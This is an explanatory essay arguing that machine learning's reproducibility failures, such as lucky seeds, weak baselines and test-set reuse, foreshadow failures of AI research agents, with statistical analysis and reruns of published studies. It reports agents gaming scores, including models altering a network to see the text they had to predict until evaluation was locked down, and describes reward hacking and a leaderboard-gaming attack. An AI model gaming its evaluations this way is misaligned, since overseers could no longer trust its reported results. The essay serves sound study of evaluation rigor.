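# Machine learning's own reproducibility failures as a precedent for AI agents that do machine learning research

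## What is being compared, and why

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its researchers settle most disputes about methods by running the competing methods on an agreed benchmark, which is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule, and preferring the one with the higher score. They accept a new algorithm largely because it beats the best existing one on a relevant benchmark, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the field's "iron rule".

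The rule has driven fast progress, but some reported gains shrank or vanished when other researchers checked them, for example because the original result depended on a lucky random seed or a comparison with a poorly tuned rival method. AI systems called research agents now propose, code, run and judge machine learning experiments with little human help, and their developers often reward them for improving the same scores that human researchers have pursued for decades. The claim at issue is therefore that human machine learning research is the closest precedent for these agents, closer than psychology's replication crisis, and that its failures are the most likely to recur.

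### One ordinary study

A researcher has thought of a new way to train an image classifier, a program that labels photographs as showing a dog, a truck and so on. She starts by choosing a dataset of labeled photographs and dividing it into three parts. The model learns from the training set. She uses the validation set during development to choose between versions of the model. She doesn't use the test set until the end, when she measures the chosen model on it, ideally once. A Max Planck Institute page, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, summarizes the core of this arrangement: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

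She is already free to choose which dataset to use, which photographs to throw out as faulty, and where to draw the dividing lines. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022), which compares errors in psychology and machine learning, points to translation researchers who filtered their data in ways that made the prediction problem easier. She can also make a mistake without choosing anything. If she adjusts the brightness of every photograph using an average over the whole dataset, the training data now contain some information from the test data. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) lists this kind of scaling as an example of data leakage, in which information from the evaluation data reaches the model during training or selection.

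Then she trains the model. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start at random values, and the photographs arrive in random order. She picks the seed, a number that fixes both, and decides whether to train once or with several seeds. She also sets the hyperparameters, the settings that must be in place before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the weights. Usually she tries many combinations and keeps the changes that improve the validation score, which is called hill-climbing. She decides how many combinations to try, when to stop, and whether to mention them in the paper. Hullman and colleagues observe that authors often leave out how many models they trained before the one they present.

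The researcher next chooses the baseline, the existing method that her new one has to beat. She may copy its score from an old paper, run it with default settings, or tune it as hard as her own. Lones recommends equal tuning, with fresh implementations of every method, repeated evaluations and a statistical test. That option takes the most work and is the least likely to make her idea look good.

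Finally she opens the test set and reports a score. She chooses the measure, and if she dislikes the score she can change something and test again without telling anyone. But any score reflects both the model's quality and luck, so the best of several scores tends to overstate the quality. This upward bias is called the selection effect. It does little harm on the validation set, provided that the model is then scored on an untouched test set.

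None of this requires dishonesty. A researcher who makes each choice after seeing how it affects the result can steer towards the answer she wants without noticing. Critics of psychology call this the "garden of forking paths", and Hullman and colleagues find much the same thing in machine learning.

### Five failure patterns

Five patterns recur in the human record.

- Picking seeds and hyperparameters means presenting the luckiest or most heavily tuned run as typical of the method: a researcher trains with twenty seeds and prints only the best accuracy.
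- A weak baseline is a rival that never had a fair chance: the new method gets a week of tuning while the old one runs on default settings.
- Benchmark overfitting is a gain on one test set that shrinks or vanishes on new data of the same kind: a classifier two points ahead on the familiar photographs loses its lead on a fresh batch from the same source.
- Test-set reuse means letting test scores guide development: a team checks the test score after every change and keeps the changes that raise it.
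- Leaderboard chasing is work aimed at a high place in a public ranking of models by score, whether or not the method improves: a company tries thirty variants in private and publishes the one that ranks highest.

Test-set reuse is a practice that can lead to benchmark overfitting. The reuse is adaptive when earlier scores on the same data shape the next experiment. It can also be collective. Lones points out that even if every researcher uses the test set only once, the community uses it many times, and the top entry may be one that fits the test set's quirks by chance.

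All five can happen within the rules. Reward hacking is broader and covers any way of raising the measured score that defeats the purpose of the measure, including outright cheating such as reading the answers.

### When the number holds and the conclusion fails

Complaints about reproducibility conflate several different failures. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, sorted 101 papers on the subject into eight topics. The largest group, about a fifth, dealt with how to tell which of two models is better, not with rerunning code. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, use a simpler division into three types. Methods reproducibility means the original code gives the same results when rerun. Results reproducibility means someone who rebuilds the method gets statistically similar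 values. Inferential reproducibility means a different experimental setup supports the same conclusion.

Fixing a random seed can make a number reproducible without adding evidence for the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose the researcher ranks several network designs by test accuracy, retrains them with a different seed and gets a different winner. The usual remedy is to fix the seed, so that everyone who runs her code gets the same ranking, but the evidence for that ranking still comes from one seed. Bouthillier and colleagues distinguish a model, meaning a design together with its training procedure, from an instance, meaning one trained copy. Scientific claims are about the model, but training with a single seed tests only one instance of it.

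A flawed comparison does similar damage. Raff and colleagues cite metric learning, a family of methods for judging how alike two items are, where papers credited gains to a new technique when they had also switched to newer network components and optimizers. Rerunning the code reproduces the gains, but the explanation for them is still wrong.

With research agents, the conclusions are a greater worry than the numbers. If an agent's developers keep its code, seeds and logs, anyone with the hardware can regenerate its numbers, but that doesn't establish that its method beats the old one. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers often revise their conclusions about the best algorithm when they change or widen the experimental settings.

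### Selecting on a score and training on it

A research agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure. The agent repeats the steps of an ordinary study without pausing. It reads the earlier results, proposes a change, writes the code, runs it, reads the score and proposes another change. The score can affect the agent in two ways, and Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*.

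One of their tasks was to improve a method for training a small language model so that it solved more mathematics problems after a fixed training time. A larger language model wrote ideas in plain English and turned each one into changes to a baseline program. A cluster of processors ran each modified program and returned the small model's accuracy on a validation set. In the first experiment, the system used these scores to select ideas, without changing the weights of the model that proposed them. It kept the ideas that beat the baseline and asked the model for variants that combined their strengths. Each batch of 50 also included entirely new ideas, though fewer over time. Within ten rounds, the best idea had reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the baseline.

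In the second experiment, reinforcement learning adjusted the weights of an open model, Qwen3-30B, to make high-scoring ideas more probable. Over 40 rounds, the average accuracy of its ideas, counting failed runs as zero, rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best idea in each round did not clearly improve. The model had learned to propose ideas that ran reliably, and on a companion task, 119 of the 128 ideas in a late batch used one of two simple tricks, up from 51 at the start.

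A score can be used for selection or for training, and the two uses call for different remedies. Selection inflates the winner's score, which testing on fresh data will reveal. Training can build habits into the agent. If picking lucky seeds raised its score, the agent may keep doing so in its next project. Testing on fresh data will reveal the inflated result there, but it won't remove the habit.

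Some of the old patterns appear in the selection experiment itself. The 69.4% is the highest score among about 500 ideas from one model, and each idea's score was already the peak validation accuracy during its training run. Selecting the highest scores in this way could explain the 0.6-point lead over the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment, who scored 68.8%, but not the 21-point gain over the baseline. However, the winning idea only changed settings that the baseline program already offered, which suggests that part of the gain came from how little the baseline had been tuned. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the ideas carry over to other datasets or larger scales.

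### The argument from shared task and reward

Set out in steps, the claim runs as follows.

1. Research agents work on the tasks that human machine learning researchers work on.
2. The same scores decide what counts as success.
3. Agents have the same free choices of seed, tuning, baseline, data and reporting.
4. Agents are under the same pressure to raise the score.
5. Therefore agents will tend to fail in similar ways.

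It is easy to accept that the task and score are the same as for human researchers, at least for agents of this kind. Si and colleagues took one task from a university course and the other from a public speed contest in training small language models, and both had human leaderboards. The choices open to agents and humans match less closely, because whoever builds an agent's environment can restrict what it may change. Si and colleagues fixed the data and the time limit, and they locked down the evaluation after models had several times altered the network in ways that let it see the text it had to predict. They left the rest open, from heavy hyperparameter tuning to new designs.

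The premise most open to dispute is that agents face pressure similar to that on researchers. Researchers get into the top conferences by reporting better benchmark results, and Hullman and colleagues describe how this tempts them to, for example, choose the performance measure after seeing the results. That pressure works through ambition and careers, over months. An agent has no career, but a program ranks its attempts or an optimizer adjusts its weights within hours or days.

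Whether this difference matters depends on what caused the human failures. If the causes were vanity and deadlines, agents might avoid them. But if the failures come from keeping the best of many noisy scores, motive doesn't matter, and agents could do worse than people simply because they try more things. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) argue this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, noting that an AI system can quickly run through many candidates and pick the most favourable. Both causes probably contributed to the human failures. The argument is therefore strongest for seed picking and test-set reuse, where selecting among noisy scores causes most of the harm, and weaker for leaderboard chasing, which is driven more by publicity.

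Evidence would support the claim if an agent's gains shrank on new seeds or fresh data, and shrank more when the agent had made more attempts. It would also support the claim if the agent tuned its own method more than the baseline when it was free to treat them equally. The most informative experiment would run the same agent with and without access to the score. If the bad practice appeared only with access, the reward would be the likely cause.

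It would count against the claim if agents' gains held up on data and models outside their scored experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which agents tried to reduce faults such as deception in language models, is a possible example. Anthropic reports that the best method against deception also worked on unfamiliar kinds of test and on a model 4.5 times larger. It would also count against the claim if agents went wrong mostly in ways foreign to benchmark research, such as stealing answers from the scoring system, because the history of that research would then be a poor guide to them.

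The human record may also be better than its reputation. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed 107 survey papers and found weak baselines across many fields, but little or no overfitting on several popular benchmarks, even after a decade of reuse. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) compared two rankings from each of more than 100 contests on the platform Kaggle: a public one that entrants could watch throughout, and the final one, which was based on a separate test set used only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. So if agents reuse a test set heavily and their gains still hold on new data, that would match the human precedent and refute the prediction that benchmark overfitting must return.

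### Why plans for alignment research depend on the answer

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), describe handing more and more of this research to AI agents as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligent AI. In the version they examine, agents start with empirical work, then help build safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) for each new generation of agents, and eventually take over primary responsibility for the research. Such plans begin with tasks that a program can score, because people can check agents' work on them most easily. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats "number-go-up" tasks as easier to evaluate than ordinary empirical science, and conceptual research as harder than either. Wen, Qiu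 and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), had agents work on training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and they call a research task outcome-gradable when a program can score its success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* gives the existence of public benchmarks, such as MASK for deception, as a reason for its choice of problem. Bowkis and colleagues see the main danger in hard-to-supervise tasks, where errors can go undetected even if no agent is scheming. But people will decide whether to trust agents with those tasks partly on the basis of scored results, and if the scores have the same faults as earlier machine learning benchmarks, people will trust the agents too much from the start.

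## What statistics predicts when the best of many results is reported

Anyone judging a scored result, whether it comes from a person or an agent, can calculate how much of it might be due to luck. They need to know the number of attempts, the spread of the scores and the size of the test set.

### The best of k equal runs

Suppose a researcher trains one method k times and changes only the seed. All the runs have the same expected accuracy μ, and their scores scatter around it in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of the k runs then scores, on average,

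μ + σ · c(k)

where c(k) is the expected largest value among k independent draws from a standard bell curve, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To find c(k), start with Φ(x), the probability that a single draw falls below x. All k draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)^k, which is therefore also the probability that the largest one does. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, and averaging x over that density gives

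c(k) = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general form of this integral, which covers the second largest draw, the third largest and so on. Statisticians have long had the values to hand: according to Harter (1961), Fisher and Yates printed a table for samples of up to 50 in 1938. For other sample sizes, Chen and Tyler (1999) offer a shortcut, Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/k)), which comes within 0.02 of the exact value for 5, 20 and 100 runs.

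Suppose a paper claims that a new method gains 0.4 accuracy points over a baseline whose average accuracy is well known. Suppose also that the method is actually no better than the baseline, and that scores vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

| Runs tried | c(k) | Average apparent gain (points) | Chance that the best run shows a gain of 0.4 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
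| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 11% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.37 | 37% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 90% |

With 20 runs, luck alone would produce nearly all of the claimed gain on average. The mean of the same 20 runs could have shown whether the gain was real. Its standard error is 0.2/√20, or about 0.045 points, so a real gain of 0.4 points would be about nine standard errors. Giving the baseline 20 runs and reporting its best one would also work on average if both methods' scores vary equally, because the inflation would then cancel.

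The numbers in the example are realistic. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small network with 500 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The mean accuracy was 90.70% and the standard deviation was 0.20 points. The formula predicts that the best of 500 such runs will score 91.31%, and Picard's best run scored 91.41%. With 10,000 seeds and shorter training, the best and worst runs were 1.82 points apart.

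Picard also observed that researchers may search for a lucky seed without meaning to. A small change to a program alters its random choices, so a researcher who tries forty useless tweaks and keeps the best has in effect drawn forty seeds. k should therefore count every experiment run, not just the seeds listed in the paper. The same applies to an agent that hill-climbs. For the roughly 500 ideas in the selection experiment by Si and colleagues, c(k) is about 3, so a chance scatter of only 0.2 points could account for the 0.6-point lead over the best student.

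The ideas were not equally good, so σ · c(k) is only an upper limit on the average inflation. When candidates differ in true quality, the winner is chosen partly on merit.

### A better model but not a better method

A lucky run may produce a better model. Part of the scatter between seeds arises because different starting weights can lead to networks that are more or less accurate on all photographs of that kind. The rest comes from the limited size of the test set. Two equally accurate networks make different mistakes, and the test set happens to contain more of one network's mistakes than the other's.

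Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated the two parts by training the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After full training, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but Jordan estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. When the test set was split in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by just 0.02 points, which confirmed that nearly all of the variation came from luck with particular test images.

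When training stopped after four passes through the data, however, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, of which 0.52 was real. Jordan found a similar result when adapting BERT-Large, an older language model, to a new task, where the standard deviation was 2.24 points, of which 2.08 were real. In cases like these, training many times and keeping the best result does yield a better model.

It still isn't evidence about the method. An engineer can use the winning weights, but anyone who trains the method again draws a new seed and should expect μ. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, therefore count a training method as reproducible only if it works for most random starting points.

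The same distinction applies to programs written by agents. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several independent programs for each of a set of fixed ideas. They took the top-scoring program for the idea with the best average and compared it with fresh implementations of that idea, on data not used in the selection. The chosen program still scored higher, by an average of 0.38 accuracy points when the agents worked under tight limits and 0.45 when they had more freedom. It was a better program, but its score overstated what the next person to implement the idea could expect. The lead on the median task was only 0.02 to 0.03 points, so a few tasks account for most of the average.

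### Tests fixed in advance and tests chosen along the way

Different models can also profit from luck in the test set, and here the order of events matters. Suppose first that a researcher settles on k models before looking at a test set of n examples. A result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one model's score is off by more than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k scores is off by that much is at most k times larger, a step known as the union bound. Setting the total to 5% and solving for ε gives

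ε = √( ln(40k) / 2n )

With n = 10,000, the margin of error is 1.4 points for one model and 2.3 points for a thousand. Testing 999 more models adds less than one point because the error is of order √(log k / n), which grows slowly with k, the number of models.

This argument no longer holds once earlier scores shape later models. The researcher has not chosen the thousandth model in advance, and it could be any of the models she might have built in response to the 999 scores before it. Even if each score could take only two values, there would be 2^999 possible histories, and the union bound would have to cover a model for each. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to k, so the worst-case error is of order √(k / n). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes the change as "an exponential loss in k".

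Ignoring constants, if n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, √(log k / n) is 2.6 percentage points and √(k / n) is 32. With an error of 32 points, a model that scored 90% might have a true accuracy of 58%.

### Climbing a leaderboard with coin flips

Error can grow as fast as the larger figure implies, and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how. Its setting is a contest like those on Kaggle, where an entrant submits a list of labels for the test items and the host returns a score based on some of them. If every label is yes or no, an entrant who knows nothing about the task can proceed as follows.

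1. Submit k lists of labels chosen by coin flips.
2. Note the scores, which all lie close to 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below.
3. Discard the lists that scored below 50%.
4. For each item, take a majority vote among the remaining lists, and submit the result.

With 10,000 scored items, a surviving list is right about 50.4% of the time on average. Voting increases that small advantage in proportion to the square root of the number of lists that vote, so an entrant who starts with 1,000 lists scores about 57%. The gain grows as √(k / n), where k is the number of starting lists and n is the number of scored items. It is 7 points here rather than 32 because the formula omits a constant. On fresh items the final list would be right half the time, since it contains no information about the task.

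Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough. The procedure is also plausible in practice. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that it resembles ensembling, the ordinary practice of combining several models into one predictor.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 labels behind the public leaderboard and 8,000 in reserve. The attack strongly inflated the public score, but accuracy on the reserve labels stayed at chance. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was too fine to prevent the attack. It works with any rounding finer than about 1/√n, where n is the number of public labels, or 1.6 percentage points in this case.

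Their remedy, the Ladder mechanism, gives entrants less feedback. The host keeps track of the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a set step, the host publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise the host repeats the old best score. An entrant who submits coin flips gets the same number back almost every time and can't tell which lists were slightly above 50%, so the sorting in step 3 becomes impossible. A few lists will set new records, but each record makes the next one harder to set, so the number of records grows only with the logarithm of k.

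The proof counts the possible histories of the host's replies. With a step of 5 points, the published score can improve only about twenty times between 0% and 100%, and the times and values of those improvements determine the whole sequence of a thousand replies. The union bound therefore covers far fewer histories, and the error falls to order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). For n = 10,000, again without constants, that is 12 points after a thousand submissions and 13 after a million. The guarantee is not tight, but it hardly weakens with use, whereas √(k / n) passes 100 points well before the millionth submission. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every submission.

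Blum and Hardt also built a version that sets its own step, publishing a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. A version of the attack redesigned to exploit the Ladder inflated the score no more than picking the best of k random lists would. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay tested whether the Ladder distorts an honest ranking, not how well it prevents overfitting.

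### A holdout set that lasts longer

A contest host needs only the best score, but a researcher may want to check many findings on the same data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) designed a reusable holdout, or set of data kept back for checking, for this purpose in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The researcher can use the training set freely but can access the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout.

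For each finding, such as the accuracy of a classifier, Thresholdout compares the training value with the holdout value. If they roughly agree, it returns the training value, and the researcher learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that barely change when any one person's record changes. Because the answers hardly depend on any single example, the researcher has little chance to fit the quirks of the sample. The number of checks can be exponentially large in n, as long as fewer than roughly n² of them fail.

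Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on pure noise, using 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. Following a common routine, a simulated analyst found the attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation also appeared in the holdout set, and combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When the analyst accessed the holdout set through Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, which was the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout. Both experiments used looser settings than the proof requires, so their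 good results are evidence beyond what the theorem guarantees.

Adding noise slows overfitting to the test set but doesn't stop it. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that such mechanisms support quadratically more queries than an ordinary holdout set in the worst case. Arora and Zhang give the corresponding error as k^(1/4)/√n for k queries on n examples. With 1,000 queries and 10,000 examples, that is about 6 percentage points, compared with 32 without noise.

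### Why short descriptions cannot overfit much

The proof for the Ladder is a case of a more general result, which Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply to research agents. Before anyone looks at the validation set, fix a finite collection M of possible descriptions, along with a decoder that turns each description into a model without consulting the validation set. Measure error on a scale from 0 to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the validation error of every model in the collection lies within

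√( ln(2|M| / δ) / 2n )

of its true error, where |M| is the number of descriptions. This is the formula for tests fixed in advance, with |M| in place of k. The researcher may look at the validation scores as often as she likes before choosing a description. What counts is how many descriptions she had to choose from.

A description of b bits can take 2^b forms, so the error with n examples is of order √(b / n). With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.3 points for a 10-bit description, 6 points for 100 bits and 19 points for 1,000 bits. The 10-bit margin matches the margin for a thousand models fixed in advance because picking one of a thousand takes about 10 bits.

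An overfitted model gets part of its score from accidents in one particular sample, such as which photographs happen to be mislabeled, so its description has to contain information about those accidents. Writing out the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no items takes 10,000 bits, and an instruction to use a certain network with a larger batch size is too short to contain them. A short description has few possible wordings, all of which were available before anyone collected the sample, so it is unlikely that any of them would match the accidents by chance.

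Dwork and colleagues proved the underlying theorem in 2015. Arora and Zhang later applied it to human research by imagining a referee who knows everything about the field up to the day the test set was created, but nothing discovered since. The theorem's limit on a model's true error depends on the length of the shortest instructions from which this referee could reproduce the model. Arora and Zhang described ResNet-152, a well-known image classifier, in 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted. Its measured error on 50,000 images was 4.49%, and the theorem gave an upper limit of 7.4% to 9.5% on its true error. Those limits are loose but useful, given how many researchers had reused the same images.

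Bertran and colleagues apply the theorem to agents in two ways. In one, the agent submits models and learns only whether each beats the best so far. This is a stricter ladder than Blum and Hardt's because it never returns a score. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, about 14 million histories of replies could lead to the seventh improvement, compared with 2^50 (about a million billion) if every reply could vary freely. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin of error is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh, and it covers the agent's own models.

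In the other, a language model condenses the agent's finished strategy into a short prompt, and a fresh agent with no access to the validation set builds a model from it. The guarantee then covers only the rebuilt model and is much weaker. For a 32-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, the margin is about 20 points, because the formula counts every possible string of tokens, including nonsense. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and treat prompt length as a rough measure of how much the strategy could depend on the validation set.

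Both uses assume that the agent has no other information about the validation set. If a language model memorized those examples during its original training, a few words could be enough to retrieve the answers, and keeping the prompt short would no longer limit anything.

### Worst cases and ordinary research

All of these effects can occur without dishonesty. The entrant who used coin flips is gaming the contest, but a researcher who combines her best-scoring models by vote does something similar in good faith. The analyst in the pure-noise experiment even checked each attribute on separate data.

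The inflation σ · c(k) is an average that appears whenever a person or an agent runs equally good versions and reports the best as typical, whereas √(k / n) is a worst case. A thousand adaptive tests might ruin a test set or barely harm it, depending on how the researcher uses the scores. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes the gap between this theory and practice. One explanation it offers is that developers explore fewer distinct hypotheses than their number of experiments suggests. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* gives another in its title, which is that competing models tend to resemble one another. Blum and Hardt suggest a third, that researchers who check only whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to their own work.

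All three explanations depend on researchers' habits, which no theorem guarantees and agents may not share. An agent that logs every score to the last decimal place and rereads the log before each experiment has more information to overfit with than a researcher who remembers only her best score. Experiments are needed to find out whether the agent uses that information.

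## Reruns of published experiments: seeds, tuning and baselines

Lucky random seeds can inflate a published gain, and so can tuning the new method more than the old one. Measuring the inflation in a particular case requires repeating the experiment with more seeds or tuning both methods equally hard. Researchers have done this in several areas of machine learning since 2017. Some of the gains they checked vanished, some shrank, and some held up.

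### Ten runs of one algorithm

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, used a standard algorithm, TRPO, to train a simulated robot called HalfCheetah to run. They trained it ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the two learning curves was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so the experiment shows that five runs can mislead but not how often they do. Papers of the time sometimes averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few.

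With so few runs, even a large lead can be due to chance. On another robot, the algorithm ACKTR scored 44% higher than another algorithm, DDPG, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 81% lower to 112% higher.

The choice of code also affected results. Three public implementations of TRPO, run with the same hyperparameters, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah. A researcher who used the weakest as a baseline could have reported a ninefold gain for the strongest, although both implement the same algorithm.

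Some differences between algorithms were too large for seeds to explain. DDPG averaged 5,037 points on HalfCheetah and TRPO 1,255, and their confidence intervals were far apart. On a hopping robot the order reversed, with TRPO at 2,965 and DDPG at 1,632. A paper that showed only one robot could therefore have presented either algorithm as the better one.

### Thirty questions, ten seeds

By 2025 the same problem had appeared in language models that solve mathematics problems by reasoning at length. Here the seed fixes the random choices a trained model makes while writing its answers, not those made in training. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) first tested nine models with 20 seeds each. A popular benchmark, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, taken from a mathematics competition, so one extra correct answer raises a model's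 score by 3.3 percentage points.

They then retested published models on six benchmarks with the same software and hardware, and averaged ten runs on the smallest benchmarks. Developers had built several of the models by training the same small DeepSeek model, R1-Distill 1.5B, further with reinforcement learning. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for some of these, with the standard deviation across runs. AIME'25 is the following year's competition.

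| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% for their three models on several benchmarks, including AIME. The rerun found no significant gain. Luck could easily produce a difference of that size. Single runs of the starting model have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the best of ten would score about 36% on average.

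DeepScaleR still beat its starting model by about 8 points on both AIME'24 and AIME'25, a lead of more than three standard errors each time. STILL-3 is harder to judge. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement, but by their own figures STILL-3 led by 6 points on AIME'24, or about 2.6 standard errors. On AIME'25 the lead fell to 1.7 points. One of their charts compares the averages of retrained models with the spread of single runs of the starting model, which is harsh because an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run.

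Seeds were only one source of variation. The same model's score on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, moved average scores by up to 15 points. If a researcher compares a new model with a baseline score copied from an earlier paper, some of the difference may therefore come from the computers or the temperature used.

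### How unequal tuning creates a gain

More seeds do not make a comparison fair if one method has had better hyperparameters from the start. For example, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, a network design from 1997, with newer designs that had beaten it at predicting the next word of a text, including the recurrent highway network. The usual score for this task is perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

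An automatic tuner searched for good hyperparameters for each design, with the same limits on model size. These are the results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text:

| Design | Best earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after equal tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Apparent winner | Highway network, by 3.6 | LSTM, by 3.9 |

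Both published figures were measured honestly. But tuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points and the highway network by only 3.2. Melis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which they consider nearly unavoidable. Anyone developing a new design tries many settings to get it to work, while the old design is run with whatever settings its last user chose. The gain from the extra tuning then looks like an advantage of the new design.

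Luck cannot explain the reversal. Retraining with new seeds moved perplexity by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable. Nor did the tuner just pick lucky runs. Its best validation scores beat the average of the reruns by only about one standard deviation. Picking the best of 1,500 equally good runs, roughly the number it tried for one LSTM, would have produced a gap of more than three standard deviations.

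The evidence is weaker that the LSTM is the better design than that the highway network had no proven lead. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, and the two designs were practically tied on a third dataset, where they trained for less time than the original researchers had. But a separate group working at the same time got an LSTM down to a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank, so the strong LSTM result was not limited to one laboratory.

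Good settings may not carry over between datasets. An LSTM with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on a second dataset, Wikitext-2. Tuning it on Wikitext-2 lowered that to 65.9. This difference is larger than the gap between the best LSTM and the best highway network on Wikitext-2.

Research agents can tune just as unequally. An agent that changes its own method 500 times and keeps the improvements has tuned it 500 times, while the baseline gets no tuning unless someone instructs the agent to do it or builds that step into the scaffold. This difference in tuning probably explains part of the gain in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

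### Simple rivals in recommendation and image generation

A paper can also leave out the strongest competing method. Recommender systems predict which films, articles or products a person will want, and from about 2015 researchers proposed many neural networks for the task. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 such papers. They asked the papers' authors for any code or data that was not already public, but obtained working code and at least one usable dataset for only seven papers.

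They ran the original code for those seven with the settings its authors had reported as best. They added simple baselines, such as recommending whatever people with similar tastes had chosen, and tried 35 settings for each. Six of the seven neural methods often did worse than these baselines. The seventh beat them but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), an extended study, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

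One of the losing methods was Collaborative Memory Networks. The paper that introduced it reported beating every rival on three datasets, but did not explain how those rivals were tuned. The rerun measured how often an item that the user had really chosen appeared among the top five suggestions. On a dataset of scientific articles, the neural method scored 80.7% and the best simple method 82.3%. On images from Pinterest, the figures were 68.7% and 70.2%. On product reviews from the site Epinions, the neural method beat the simple personalized methods, 42.0% to 38.2%, but recommending the most popular items to everybody scored 54.3%.

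The margins on the first two datasets are small, so the neural method was about as good as much simpler methods that had been available for years. The original paper had included one of these simpler methods, but without a setting that reduces the influence of items with little data.

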